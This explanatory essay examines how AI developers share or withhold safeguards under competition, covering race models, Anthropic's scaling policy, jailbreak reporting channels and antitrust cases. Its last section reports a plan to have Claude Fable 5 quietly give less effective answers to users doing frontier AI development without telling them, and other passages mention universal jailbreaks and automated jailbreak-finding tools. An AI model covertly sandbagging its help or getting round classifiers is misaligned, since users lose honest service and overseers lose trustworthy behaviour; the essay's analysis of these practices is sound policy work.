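The average risk is about 1.3% whether the two developers use one safeguard or two, because each has a 10% chance of relying on a useless one. But if they share a safeguard, any flaw in it affects both. With two independent safeguards, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is flawed, and if someone discovers the flaw, customers can move to the other developer while the first repairs it. With a shared safeguard, customers don't have that option. Coinciding failures are also worse if two catastrophes together would do more than twice the damage of one.

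But if the competitor has no safeguard, as in the first row, sharing halves the average risk and doesn't make it more likely that both developers are unprotected. The objection applies only when the competitor would otherwise have built a good safeguard of its own. It therefore supports using different safeguards more than it supports keeping them secret. For example, developers could share tests and known attacks freely and still build their own classifiers.

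In the example, the two risks are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for accidents but less so for misuse. If attackers move to the unprotected model, the 2.49% figure is too low, and the case for sharing is stronger than in the example.

### A race for a prize with a shared hazard

The example also leaves out time and competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) includes both in an economic model. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for research into new capabilities. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

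Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, although it also spends longer at that level. If any developer loses control of its AI, the catastrophe leaves every developer with nothing. Otherwise, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

The main result comes from asking when a developer would accept one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which that month lowers the cumulative hazard. Let N be the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ a measure of how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. A racing developer counts only its own share of the hazard, V/N, but it bears the whole cost of being late. It accepts the delay only if

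V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which is the same as V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If all the developers slow down together, none of them falls behind, and they take the whole hazard into account. The condition then simplifies to V ≥ r.

Gan's calibration has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, which means that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A racing developer then needs a month of delay to reduce the hazard by about 8.3%. Developers deciding together need only 0.25%. This is what follows for the pace and the risk:

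| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One adopts the common-rule pace, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
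| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One developer acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. The model therefore calculates what incentives developers would need to race this fast and how much they would gain from a common rule, but it doesn't show that they will race this fast.

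The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because developers would go faster than the model assumes even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed race, but someone who accepts them should probably give little weight to the model's account of the prize.

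Two variations of the model approximate sharing a safeguard, although developers in the model can't choose whether to share one. In the first, every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing developers then also raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. In the second, safety research becomes 25% more productive for everyone. That would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain from more productive safety research. A better safeguard that every developer had would still help, but by less than the two-developer example implies.

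Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because no one could get ahead. This result is about capabilities, so it doesn't support sharing safety methods. The model also covers only catastrophes from loss of control, so it leaves out what attackers could do with the published findings. Gan notes that real releases come late, that developers would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would benefit too.

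He states four limits:

- Developers can't change their research share along the way, safety effort is fixed, and revenue from customers doesn't count.
- Computing power grows at the same rate whatever developers do, and the model leaves out how sharing at home affects access abroad.
- Safety learning doesn't speed up as total computing power grows.
- The inputs are illustrative and not estimates from data.

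The common rule also serves only the developers' interests. It doesn't account for what the public would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for more caution, or what the public would lose by waiting almost six years for better AI, which is a reason for less.

### How Anthropic revised its rule under competition

Anthropic's experience gives some evidence of how competition affects a proprietary protocol. When Anthropic wrote the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar rules and governments would later build on them. In 2026, it reported that this had partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas.

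Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to create agreement about danger, but its models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies didn't establish that the risk was high, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. National governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone.

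Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

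Three commitments now depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, broadly one that could do the work of a large research team, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can.
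- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Each of these Anthropic commitments requires evidence about what competitors are doing. If a rival keeps a better safeguard secret, Anthropic's promise to match it never takes effect, so sharing methods would make the commitments stronger.

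In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the earlier policy was never fully unconditional. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if others fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

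Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the revision more favourably. The old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company also kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund still worry that competitors will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules without being as open, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

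Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule clearly forced it to. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American developers are often only months apart, and he asked for legislation covering all of them. A developer can evidently show some restraint on its own, but Anthropic chose the length of this delay and could end it at any time.

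### Risk measured against competitors

Other developers also tie their rules to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little to the risk competitors already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta's threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model had the same ability.

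This way of measuring risk is right when an attacker can already get the same help from another model, because a second model with the same weakness adds little danger. But it understates the risk of accidents and loss of control, because each new system is another chance for something to go wrong. In the two-developer example, an unprotected second developer nearly doubles the total risk, from 2% to 3.96%, even though it is no more dangerous than the first.

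Relative standards can also weaken safeguards across developers. If one developer weakens its safeguards, a second can take the weaker level as its baseline, and a third can then follow the second. Each step looks small, and nobody breaks a rule. The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair point, but it supports a common standard at least as much as a relative one.

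### What developers share and what they withhold

Developers have promised to share very different amounts. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on sharing information with peers and governments, giving G42 and Anthropic 90%, Amazon 75% and OpenAI 10%. Half of the companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI has done more than its score suggests. In 2025 it took part in a pilot exercise with Anthropic to evaluate how well their models were aligned.

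In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that lets its members share information about risks and safeguards. Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it, which would at least show whether the agreement matters.

Jailbreak reports are probably the clearest case for sharing, because the same technique can work on several developers' models and a developer can usually fix the problem once it knows. Yet according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. If it relates to chemical or biological weapons, both require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved. It is unclear whether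 a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one developer may warn another whose model has the same flaw.

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its biological one. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic launched the cyber channel after a US government order shut off the model. If they are right, Anthropic could probably make its biological channel more open too, although it would still have good reason to keep the most dangerous prompts and answers confidential.

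Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across several fields, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they would benefit from better reporting channels. But developers' published terms support much of their account.

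Developers and researchers have also made some tools and standards public. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its Glasswing partners on a published scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. Developers still grade most jailbreaks by private criteria, so one company may treat a flaw as urgent while another gives it little attention.

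Anthropic also removes some passages from its published risk reports, for reasons that include public safety and intellectual property. Since July, its policy has required it to disclose these removals in general terms, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on them.

The hardest tools to share are those that find weaknesses automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The goal required Anthropic to write a report assessing the method, but not to give the method to competitors. Competitors could use it to test their own classifiers, but an attacker who obtained it could use it to get past those classifiers.

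## How a safety rule can exclude a competitor

A developer that withholds its strongest model or its best safety tools from a competitor leaves that competitor worse off, whatever the developer's reasons, but that alone doesn't make the decision unfair. Exclusion means keeping a competitor out of a market, or weakening it, by means other than a better or cheaper product. A safety rule can exclude a competitor in this way, but it can also reduce a competitor's sales simply because the competitor's product is dangerous.

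A safety rule is exclusionary to the extent that it burdens competitors more than the danger justifies. Suppose a rule requires every car to have brakes. A company that sells cars without them will lose business, but only because its cars are dangerous, and it can avoid the loss by fitting brakes. If the rule instead requires a brake that only one manufacturer makes, even though other brakes stop a car just as well, it burdens the other manufacturers without making cars safer. Many rules reduce a real danger and also burden competitors more than that danger justifies.

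Wesley Liebeler, a critic of broad theories of exclusion, observed that US courts had come to expect private antitrust plaintiffs to show harm to competition, not just harm to themselves. If a rule ruins one start-up while twenty similar firms keep prices down, customers lose little. Few companies train frontier models, so losing one would probably matter more.

### Raising rivals' costs

The main economic theory of this kind of exclusion comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency. *Raising Rivals' Costs* compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave and then hopes to recover the money through higher prices. Raising rivals' costs is safer for the firm. Rivals with higher costs produce less straight away, so the firm can raise its price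 or market share at once, even if nobody leaves, and it doesn't need larger cash reserves than its rivals. A mandatory product standard, one of the paper's examples, may exclude rivals and cost the firm behind it almost nothing.

Such a rule can increase its sponsor's profit even if it raises the sponsor's costs. In the model, one dominant firm sets the price. Many small firms accept that price and produce until their marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. A rule that raises the small firms' marginal cost makes them produce less, so the dominant firm can sell as much as before at a higher price. The dominant firm profits if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

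Let F be the rise in the small firms' marginal cost and A the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. Let m be the dominant firm's share of the market, d the elasticity of demand (how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises) and s the elasticity of the small firms' supply (how strongly they expand when it rises). The rule pays if

F / (1 + d/((1 − m)s)) > A.

With invented values of m = 0.6, d = 0.5 and s = 2, the divisor is 1.625. A rule that adds $10 a unit to the small firms' costs then lets the dominant firm charge about $6.15 more. If compliance costs the dominant firm $3 a unit, it still gains $3.15 on every unit it was already selling.

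Since the divisor is always greater than 1, a rule that raises everyone's costs by the same amount per unit doesn't meet the condition. The sponsor needs a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement in mining. The large firms paid the higher wages too, but they relied more on machines, so the agreement raised costs more for their labour-intensive competitors. A rule requiring people to review every flagged conversation might similarly favour AI developers with precise classifiers, because they would flag fewer harmless conversations.

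Customers usually lose when costs and prices rise, but safety rules are a partial exception. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that customers may gain, even at a higher price, if the change that raises costs also makes the product worth more to them. Their measure of welfare also counts only consumers' gains and firms' profits. It leaves out people who never use a dangerous model but could be harmed by it, and protecting them is the main reason for the rule.

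### Refusing access to a model

The most direct way to exclude a competitor is to deny it something it needs for its own product. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal, gives the example of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival producers. Alcoa bought no electricity from those utilities, but it gained because its rivals had to manage without their power.

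A strong cyber model is a key input for a start-up that tests software. A start-up that is refused access by a developer has to use a weaker model and more staff time. The refusal is especially suspect when the developer sells a competing service, as Anthropic does with Claude Security.

How much a refusal harms a competitor depends on how good the next-best model is. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) reports that he used weaker Anthropic models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, to reproduce the kind of findings Anthropic had announced for Mythos. He did it by dividing the work into steps such as analysis, testing and verification. His results show that other models can do this work, but not that they do it as quickly or as often as Mythos. To the extent that he is right, a refusal adds to a competitor's costs without shutting it out. A refusal that barely hurts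 a competitor probably doesn't protect the public much either, because attackers can use the same substitutes.

### Withholding a method that others must match

A company that keeps a safety method to itself can exclude competitors when a law or a large customer requires everyone to reach the same result and that method is the only practical way to reach it. If competitors may sell products without the method, the company can keep it private without excluding them.

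Table saws came close to having a safety rule that could exclude competitors. An American inventor, Dr Gass, developed a saw that detects a likely injury and stops the blade. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* recounts that Gass spent years trying to license the technology to saw manufacturers without reaching an agreement. In 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), on which Mohorovic later served, to require such technology on table saws. The next year their company, SawStop, began selling its own saw.

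Bosch later released a competing saw that pulled the blade away without damaging it. SawStop sued for patent infringement, and the lawsuit ended Bosch's US sales, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. The two companies eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed selling the saw.

A mandatory rule would have made SawStop's patents much more valuable. In 2019, the head of TTS, SawStop's owner, declined to work out a licensing scheme until it no longer looked like "a futile exercise", according to CPSC's *Letter to TTS and SawStop*. The letter also raised the concern that the company would exploit a monopoly if the rule passed. Industry Today's *SawStop To Dedicate Key Patent for Table Saw Safety* reported that SawStop answered part of this concern by promising to give a key patent to the public once a rule took effect. SawStop then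 sued a competitor over three other patents. Feldman and Dziak, in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"*, took the lawsuit as evidence that consumers would pay far more under the rule than SawStop had led the CPSC to believe.

In 2025 the CPSC withdrew the proposed rule along with several others. Feldman, by then its acting chairman, said the agency would stop prioritizing regulations that reduce competition. The dispute over who would profit from the safety method therefore helped defeat a rule that would have put it into wider use.

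An AI developer that keeps the design of a good classifier secret has less power over competitors than SawStop had with its patents, because a competitor may still invent its own classifier. A patent can block even a competitor that has built a different product, as happened to Bosch. But secrecy could also exclude competitors if a regulator required every developer to match the best safeguard on the market and only one developer knew how to do it.

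### Writing a standard around one's own technology

A company can also help write the rule so that nobody can comply without using its technology. In the early 1990s, the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator emissions research while the regulator was writing a standard for cleaner gasoline. The FTC later alleged that Unocal made false and misleading statements about this research, presenting it as free for anyone to use while pursuing patents that would let it charge substantial royalties. Refiners that followed the standard would then have had to pay Unocal, their competitor.

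No court finally decided whether the charges were true. An administrative judge ruled for Unocal, but the FTC reinstated the charges in 2004. Unocal then settled by agreeing to stop enforcing the patents, as the FTC reported. The settlement was linked to Chevron's purchase of Unocal.

Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a result rather than a method. An AI standard might require that attackers succeed in less than a certain share of attempts, instead of requiring a particular type of classifier. This is harder for AI than for gasoline because developers don't yet agree on how to measure a safeguard's strength. A regulator may therefore be tempted to copy the methods of whichever company has the most developed safety programme.

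### Controlling the code

A fair standard can still exclude a product if competitors control how the standard's owner interprets it or votes on it. The US Supreme Court considered both problems in cases about safety codes in the 1980s.

The first case concerned a device that cuts off the fuel to a heating boiler when its water runs low, since the boiler can otherwise overheat and even explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel entered with a version that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer. McDonnell & Miller's response led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

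The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, owned the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant section. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

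McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally would. He could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial. Hardin answered a question he had helped write. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's stationery without checking it.

Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But the code specified only how low the water could be when the fuel stopped. The appeals court pointed out that even a device with a delay could stop the fuel in time if the manufacturer placed it high enough. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

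Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After a newspaper reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone involved. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

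The other defendants settled, and a jury found that ASME had violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The Supreme Court considered whether ASME was responsible for people who had used its name to help a private company. Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict. Five of them held that Hardin had apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his reply as ASME's own. They reasoned that the letter was influential because of ASME's reputation, that only ASME could supervise everyone who acted in its name, and that making ASME liable only for conduct it had approved would give it a reason to avoid looking for misconduct. The three dissenters objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code, and that one fraudulent answer now exposed a non-profit to triple damages.

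The Court did not decide how antitrust law would treat a good-faith reading of the code that had reasonable support on health or safety grounds, because nobody in the case was defending one.

The second case concerned plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code permitted steel conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding its product, and one of the NFPA's expert panels agreed in December 1979. The proposal then needed a majority at the NFPA's annual meeting.

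Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. The proposal lost by four votes. A jury found that packing the meeting had subverted the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million.

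The trial judge set the verdict aside because US antitrust law protects people who petition the government, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. He considered lobbying the NFPA much the same, since so many governments adopted its code. An appeals court disagreed, and seven of the nine Supreme Court justices also rejected the immunity in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The NFPA was a private association, and some of its members had an economic interest in keeping a product out. Allied had literally followed the association's rules, but that was not enough, because a private standard can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing it.

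AI has no private body as powerful as ASME or the NFPA. The Frontier Model Forum has no say in releases under the policies that METR compared. But if insurers or large customers required an evaluator's certificate, the evaluator could gain similar power without any government giving it a formal role.

### Duties that cost everyone the same

A safety rule can also exclude competitors by imposing fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a company sells. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on outside tests, reports and secure facilities. That is 0.04% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in annual sales and 40% for a firm with $50 million. The smaller firm would struggle to stay in business, even though the law requires the same spending from both.

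Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can gain from such a duty even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more. This differs from Salop and Scheffman's model because fixed costs affect whether a firm stays in the market, and a rival's exit can be very valuable to the firms that remain.

In a hypothetical market, two identical firms each earn $400 million before fixed costs, and either would earn $900 million without the other. (These proportions come from a textbook model in which firms choose how much to produce.) Each has fixed costs of $300 million, leaving a profit of $100 million. One firm then gets a rule passed that adds $100 million to both firms' fixed costs. Its competitor can no longer make a profit and leaves, and the first firm's profit rises to $500 million. The first firm would still gain if the rule added $490 million to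 its own costs and only $100 million to its competitor's.

For the rule to exclude a competitor, the sponsor must be the firm that stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that competitors would expect the sponsor to stay, since pushing for the rule and then leaving would make no sense. This is more plausible when the sponsor is much larger. The competitor must also be able to escape the cost of the rule by leaving, and there must be no new firm ready to take its place.

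Provos makes a similar argument about a regulatory framework that Anthropic has proposed. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. If the law required them before a model could be released, the expense would become a barrier to competitors and protect Anthropic's profit margins from cheaper models. Provos points to the open-weight GLM 5.2, which in July 2026 cost about a seventh as much as Fable 5 for input and less than a tenth as much for output.

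The proposal's thresholds weaken the fixed-cost part of this argument. According to Provos, the framework covers a model only if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and its developer either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A duty costing $20 million would therefore equal at most 4% of AI revenue for a developer that met the revenue threshold, and at most 2% of the AI research budget for one that met the spending threshold. The $50 million firm would normally be exempt. Provos acknowledges that the thresholds spare small developers and may currently spare GLM.

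Provos's argument about timing is stronger. A challenger would come under the rules just as it became a serious threat, and an evaluation that delayed its release by three months could cost it far more than $20 million. Anthropic also proposes replacing the computing threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper, which could subject more of its low-cost competitors to the rules. But Provos doesn't estimate compliance costs or lost sales, so he shows a plausible way for safety rules to protect margins, but not how much they would. He also develops open-source software that works with the cheaper models, so he has some stake in the outcome.

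### Why motive alone settles nothing

A developer may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still write a safety rule that its competitors can't meet. Provos argues that a rule that burdens cheap substitutes protects margins whatever mix of conviction and self-interest produced it. The Court held ASME liable even though ASME had no wish to hurt Hydrolevel and gained nothing from its ruin. The justices considered it irrelevant whether Hardin had meant to benefit ASME, since the effect on the market was the same.

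A company can support a good safety rule for selfish reasons. SawStop's petition could have earned it a great deal of money and also prevented many people from losing fingers. If Allied Tube had sent one engineer to the meeting with accurate evidence that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, it would still have wanted the same result for the same commercial reason. But the U.S. Department of Justice and FTC wrote in their brief that presenting accurate information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits.

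Motive still has some value as evidence. James and Hardin's plan helps explain why an expert would give an answer that didn't follow from the code. An internal message describing a similar plan at an AI company would be a good reason to examine its rule closely, though investigators would still have to establish what the rule does.

### Five tests for a rule

The following tests combine points from the two Supreme Court cases, the economics of raising rivals' costs, and recent criticism of AI developers. No court or agency applies them as a set.

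1. Does the rule track danger or rivalry? It should treat equally dangerous products and users alike, whether or not they compete with its owner. Hardin's reply failed because it condemned the feature that distinguished a competitor's product, although the feature was safe if the installer put the device in the right place.
2. Does the rule bind its owner? A developer that exempts its own products from a precaution probably doesn't think the precaution essential. But Hviid and Olczak's result means that a rule can bind its owner fully and still exclude.
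3. Would a milder rule protect as well? Provos argues, for example, that governments should control the physical steps towards a biological weapon, such as DNA synthesis, before they restrict general-purpose models. He cites a trial with 153 novices in which 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the stronger models that followed.
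4. Does the owner publish its criteria and reasons? An unofficial letter hurt Hydrolevel for months before the company knew that it existed. Hurel and the Aspen Digital authors make similar complaints about the early AI access programmes.
5. Can a competitor qualify at reasonable cost? The cost includes fees, licences and waiting time, as well as the risk of showing confidential work to a rival.

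Two invented cases show how the tests work. In the first, a developer sells a service that scans software for flaws. It denies every other company that sells scanning access to its restricted cyber model, but gives access to accounting firms with weaker security. Its own scanning team uses the model freely, and it gives no reasons.

In the second case, a developer's model helps scientists design viruses for gene therapy, but the same ability could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer gives the full version only to organisations with an independently audited secure laboratory, which costs $20 million a year to run. The developer's own drug division works in such a laboratory. A ten-person biotech company that competes with this division has a spotless record but can't afford one.

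| Test | Software scanning | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger or rivalry? | Rivalry: it admits riskier users and refuses competitors | Danger: someone who stole access could do great harm |
| Binds its owner? | No | Yes, but the owner already had a laboratory |
| Would a milder rule protect as well? | Yes: the same security conditions for every applicant | Uncertain |
| Published criteria and reasons? | No | Yes |
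| Reasonable cost to qualify? | No, a competitor can't qualify at all | Not for a small company |

The first developer's refusal is exclusion, even if some of its staff sincerely worry about hackers. Counting the favourable answers can't settle the second case, which depends on whether a milder rule would work. For instance, the developer could let the biotech company use the model under supervision in a secure laboratory run by an independent organisation, so that the drug division never sees the company's research. If that would be about as safe, refusing to allow it would be exclusion. If the company's staff could too easily carry dangerous designs out of the building, the rule should stand despite the company's loss, because it helps prevent a pandemic. When the evidence is unclear, the developer deserves more benefit of the doubt here than it would over a cyber model, because nobody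 can recall a pathogen after its release.

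## Safety limits on building rival models

A software-scanning company can compete with an AI developer without attacking anyone, and a biotech company can compete with the developer's drug division without making a pathogen. Danger and competition are much harder to separate when a customer uses a model to build another frontier model, because the activity the developer calls dangerous is the competitor's business. In June 2026, Anthropic limited this kind of work in Claude Fable 5 and at first planned not to tell the affected users.

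### Why faster AI development could be dangerous

If AI models do much of the research that produces better models, their abilities could improve faster than developers can test them or governments can respond. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the two models' abilities and safety, describes the threat as AI that fully automates or greatly speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It lists weapons development, robotics and AI itself among the fields where this could threaten international security.

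Anthropic looks for two signs of this: a model that could replace the company's research staff, and a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress because of AI. Suppose a developer needs a year of safety research between model generations. If progress doubles in speed but safety research doesn't, the developer has time for only half of that research.

Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5, showed neither sign. Anthropic's staff used it extensively before the release and did not find it close to replacing them, and METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Anthropic limited Fable 5's use for AI development because it was concerned that the model would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without equally strong safeguards, not because the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had raised the same concern in a risk report in February, and it admitted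 it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

The concern is reasonable, because each developer with weak safeguards adds to the total risk. A lead also gives a careful developer time to slow down and still be ahead. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and its model let competitors work 50% faster, they could do those nine months of work in six, and Anthropic would have three months less to slow down.

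But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Anthropic postponed training in November, but it has not tied the limit on competitors to any such delay.

### Acceleration, distillation and competing use

Anthropic restricts three activities that are easy to confuse. The first is asking Claude to help build the infrastructure for training another model, such as the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. The second is distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The third, which Anthropic's contract restricts, is using Claude to develop competing AI models, whether or not they are dangerous.

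| | Help with frontier AI development | Distillation | Competing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer does | Uses the model to design chips or training systems | Trains a model on the first model's outputs | Develops a competing AI model with the service |
| Safety concern | Others reach dangerous abilities sooner | Abilities spread without the original safeguards | The contract requires none |
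| Commercial concern | Competitors improve faster | Competitors copy expensive work cheaply | Customers become competitors |
| Means of enforcement in Fable 5 | A classifier | A separate classifier | The contract, partly through the development classifier |

These activities don't always occur together. A university that trained a very capable model might raise the safety concern even if it never sold the model or competed with anyone. A company could also break the contract by using Claude to build a small, harmless chatbot.

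Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, raises both safety and commercial concerns. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its refusals or the classifiers around it, and the company that trains it avoids much of the research cost. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for the full reasoning its model produces before answering. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, believes this reasoning is especially useful for training other models. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he says Anthropic's claims about distillation by Chinese companies include too few facts to be fully believable. He has little sympathy for developers who want governments to act against companies that simply pay for ordinary answers.

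The contract term is the most familiar of the three. Anthropic called it standard across the industry, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Most people would accept that a company needn't help its competitors build their products. But the term applies whether or not those products are dangerous, so a developer that relies on it hasn't yet given a safety reason.

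### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. In the card, Anthropic announced a limit on requests aimed at developing frontier large language models, the type of AI behind Claude. Its three examples were designing AI chips, building systems that spread training across many machines, and building pre-training pipelines.

Unlike the limits on cybersecurity and biology, this one came with no notice and no switch to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic planned to make its answers less effective by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The original passage, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

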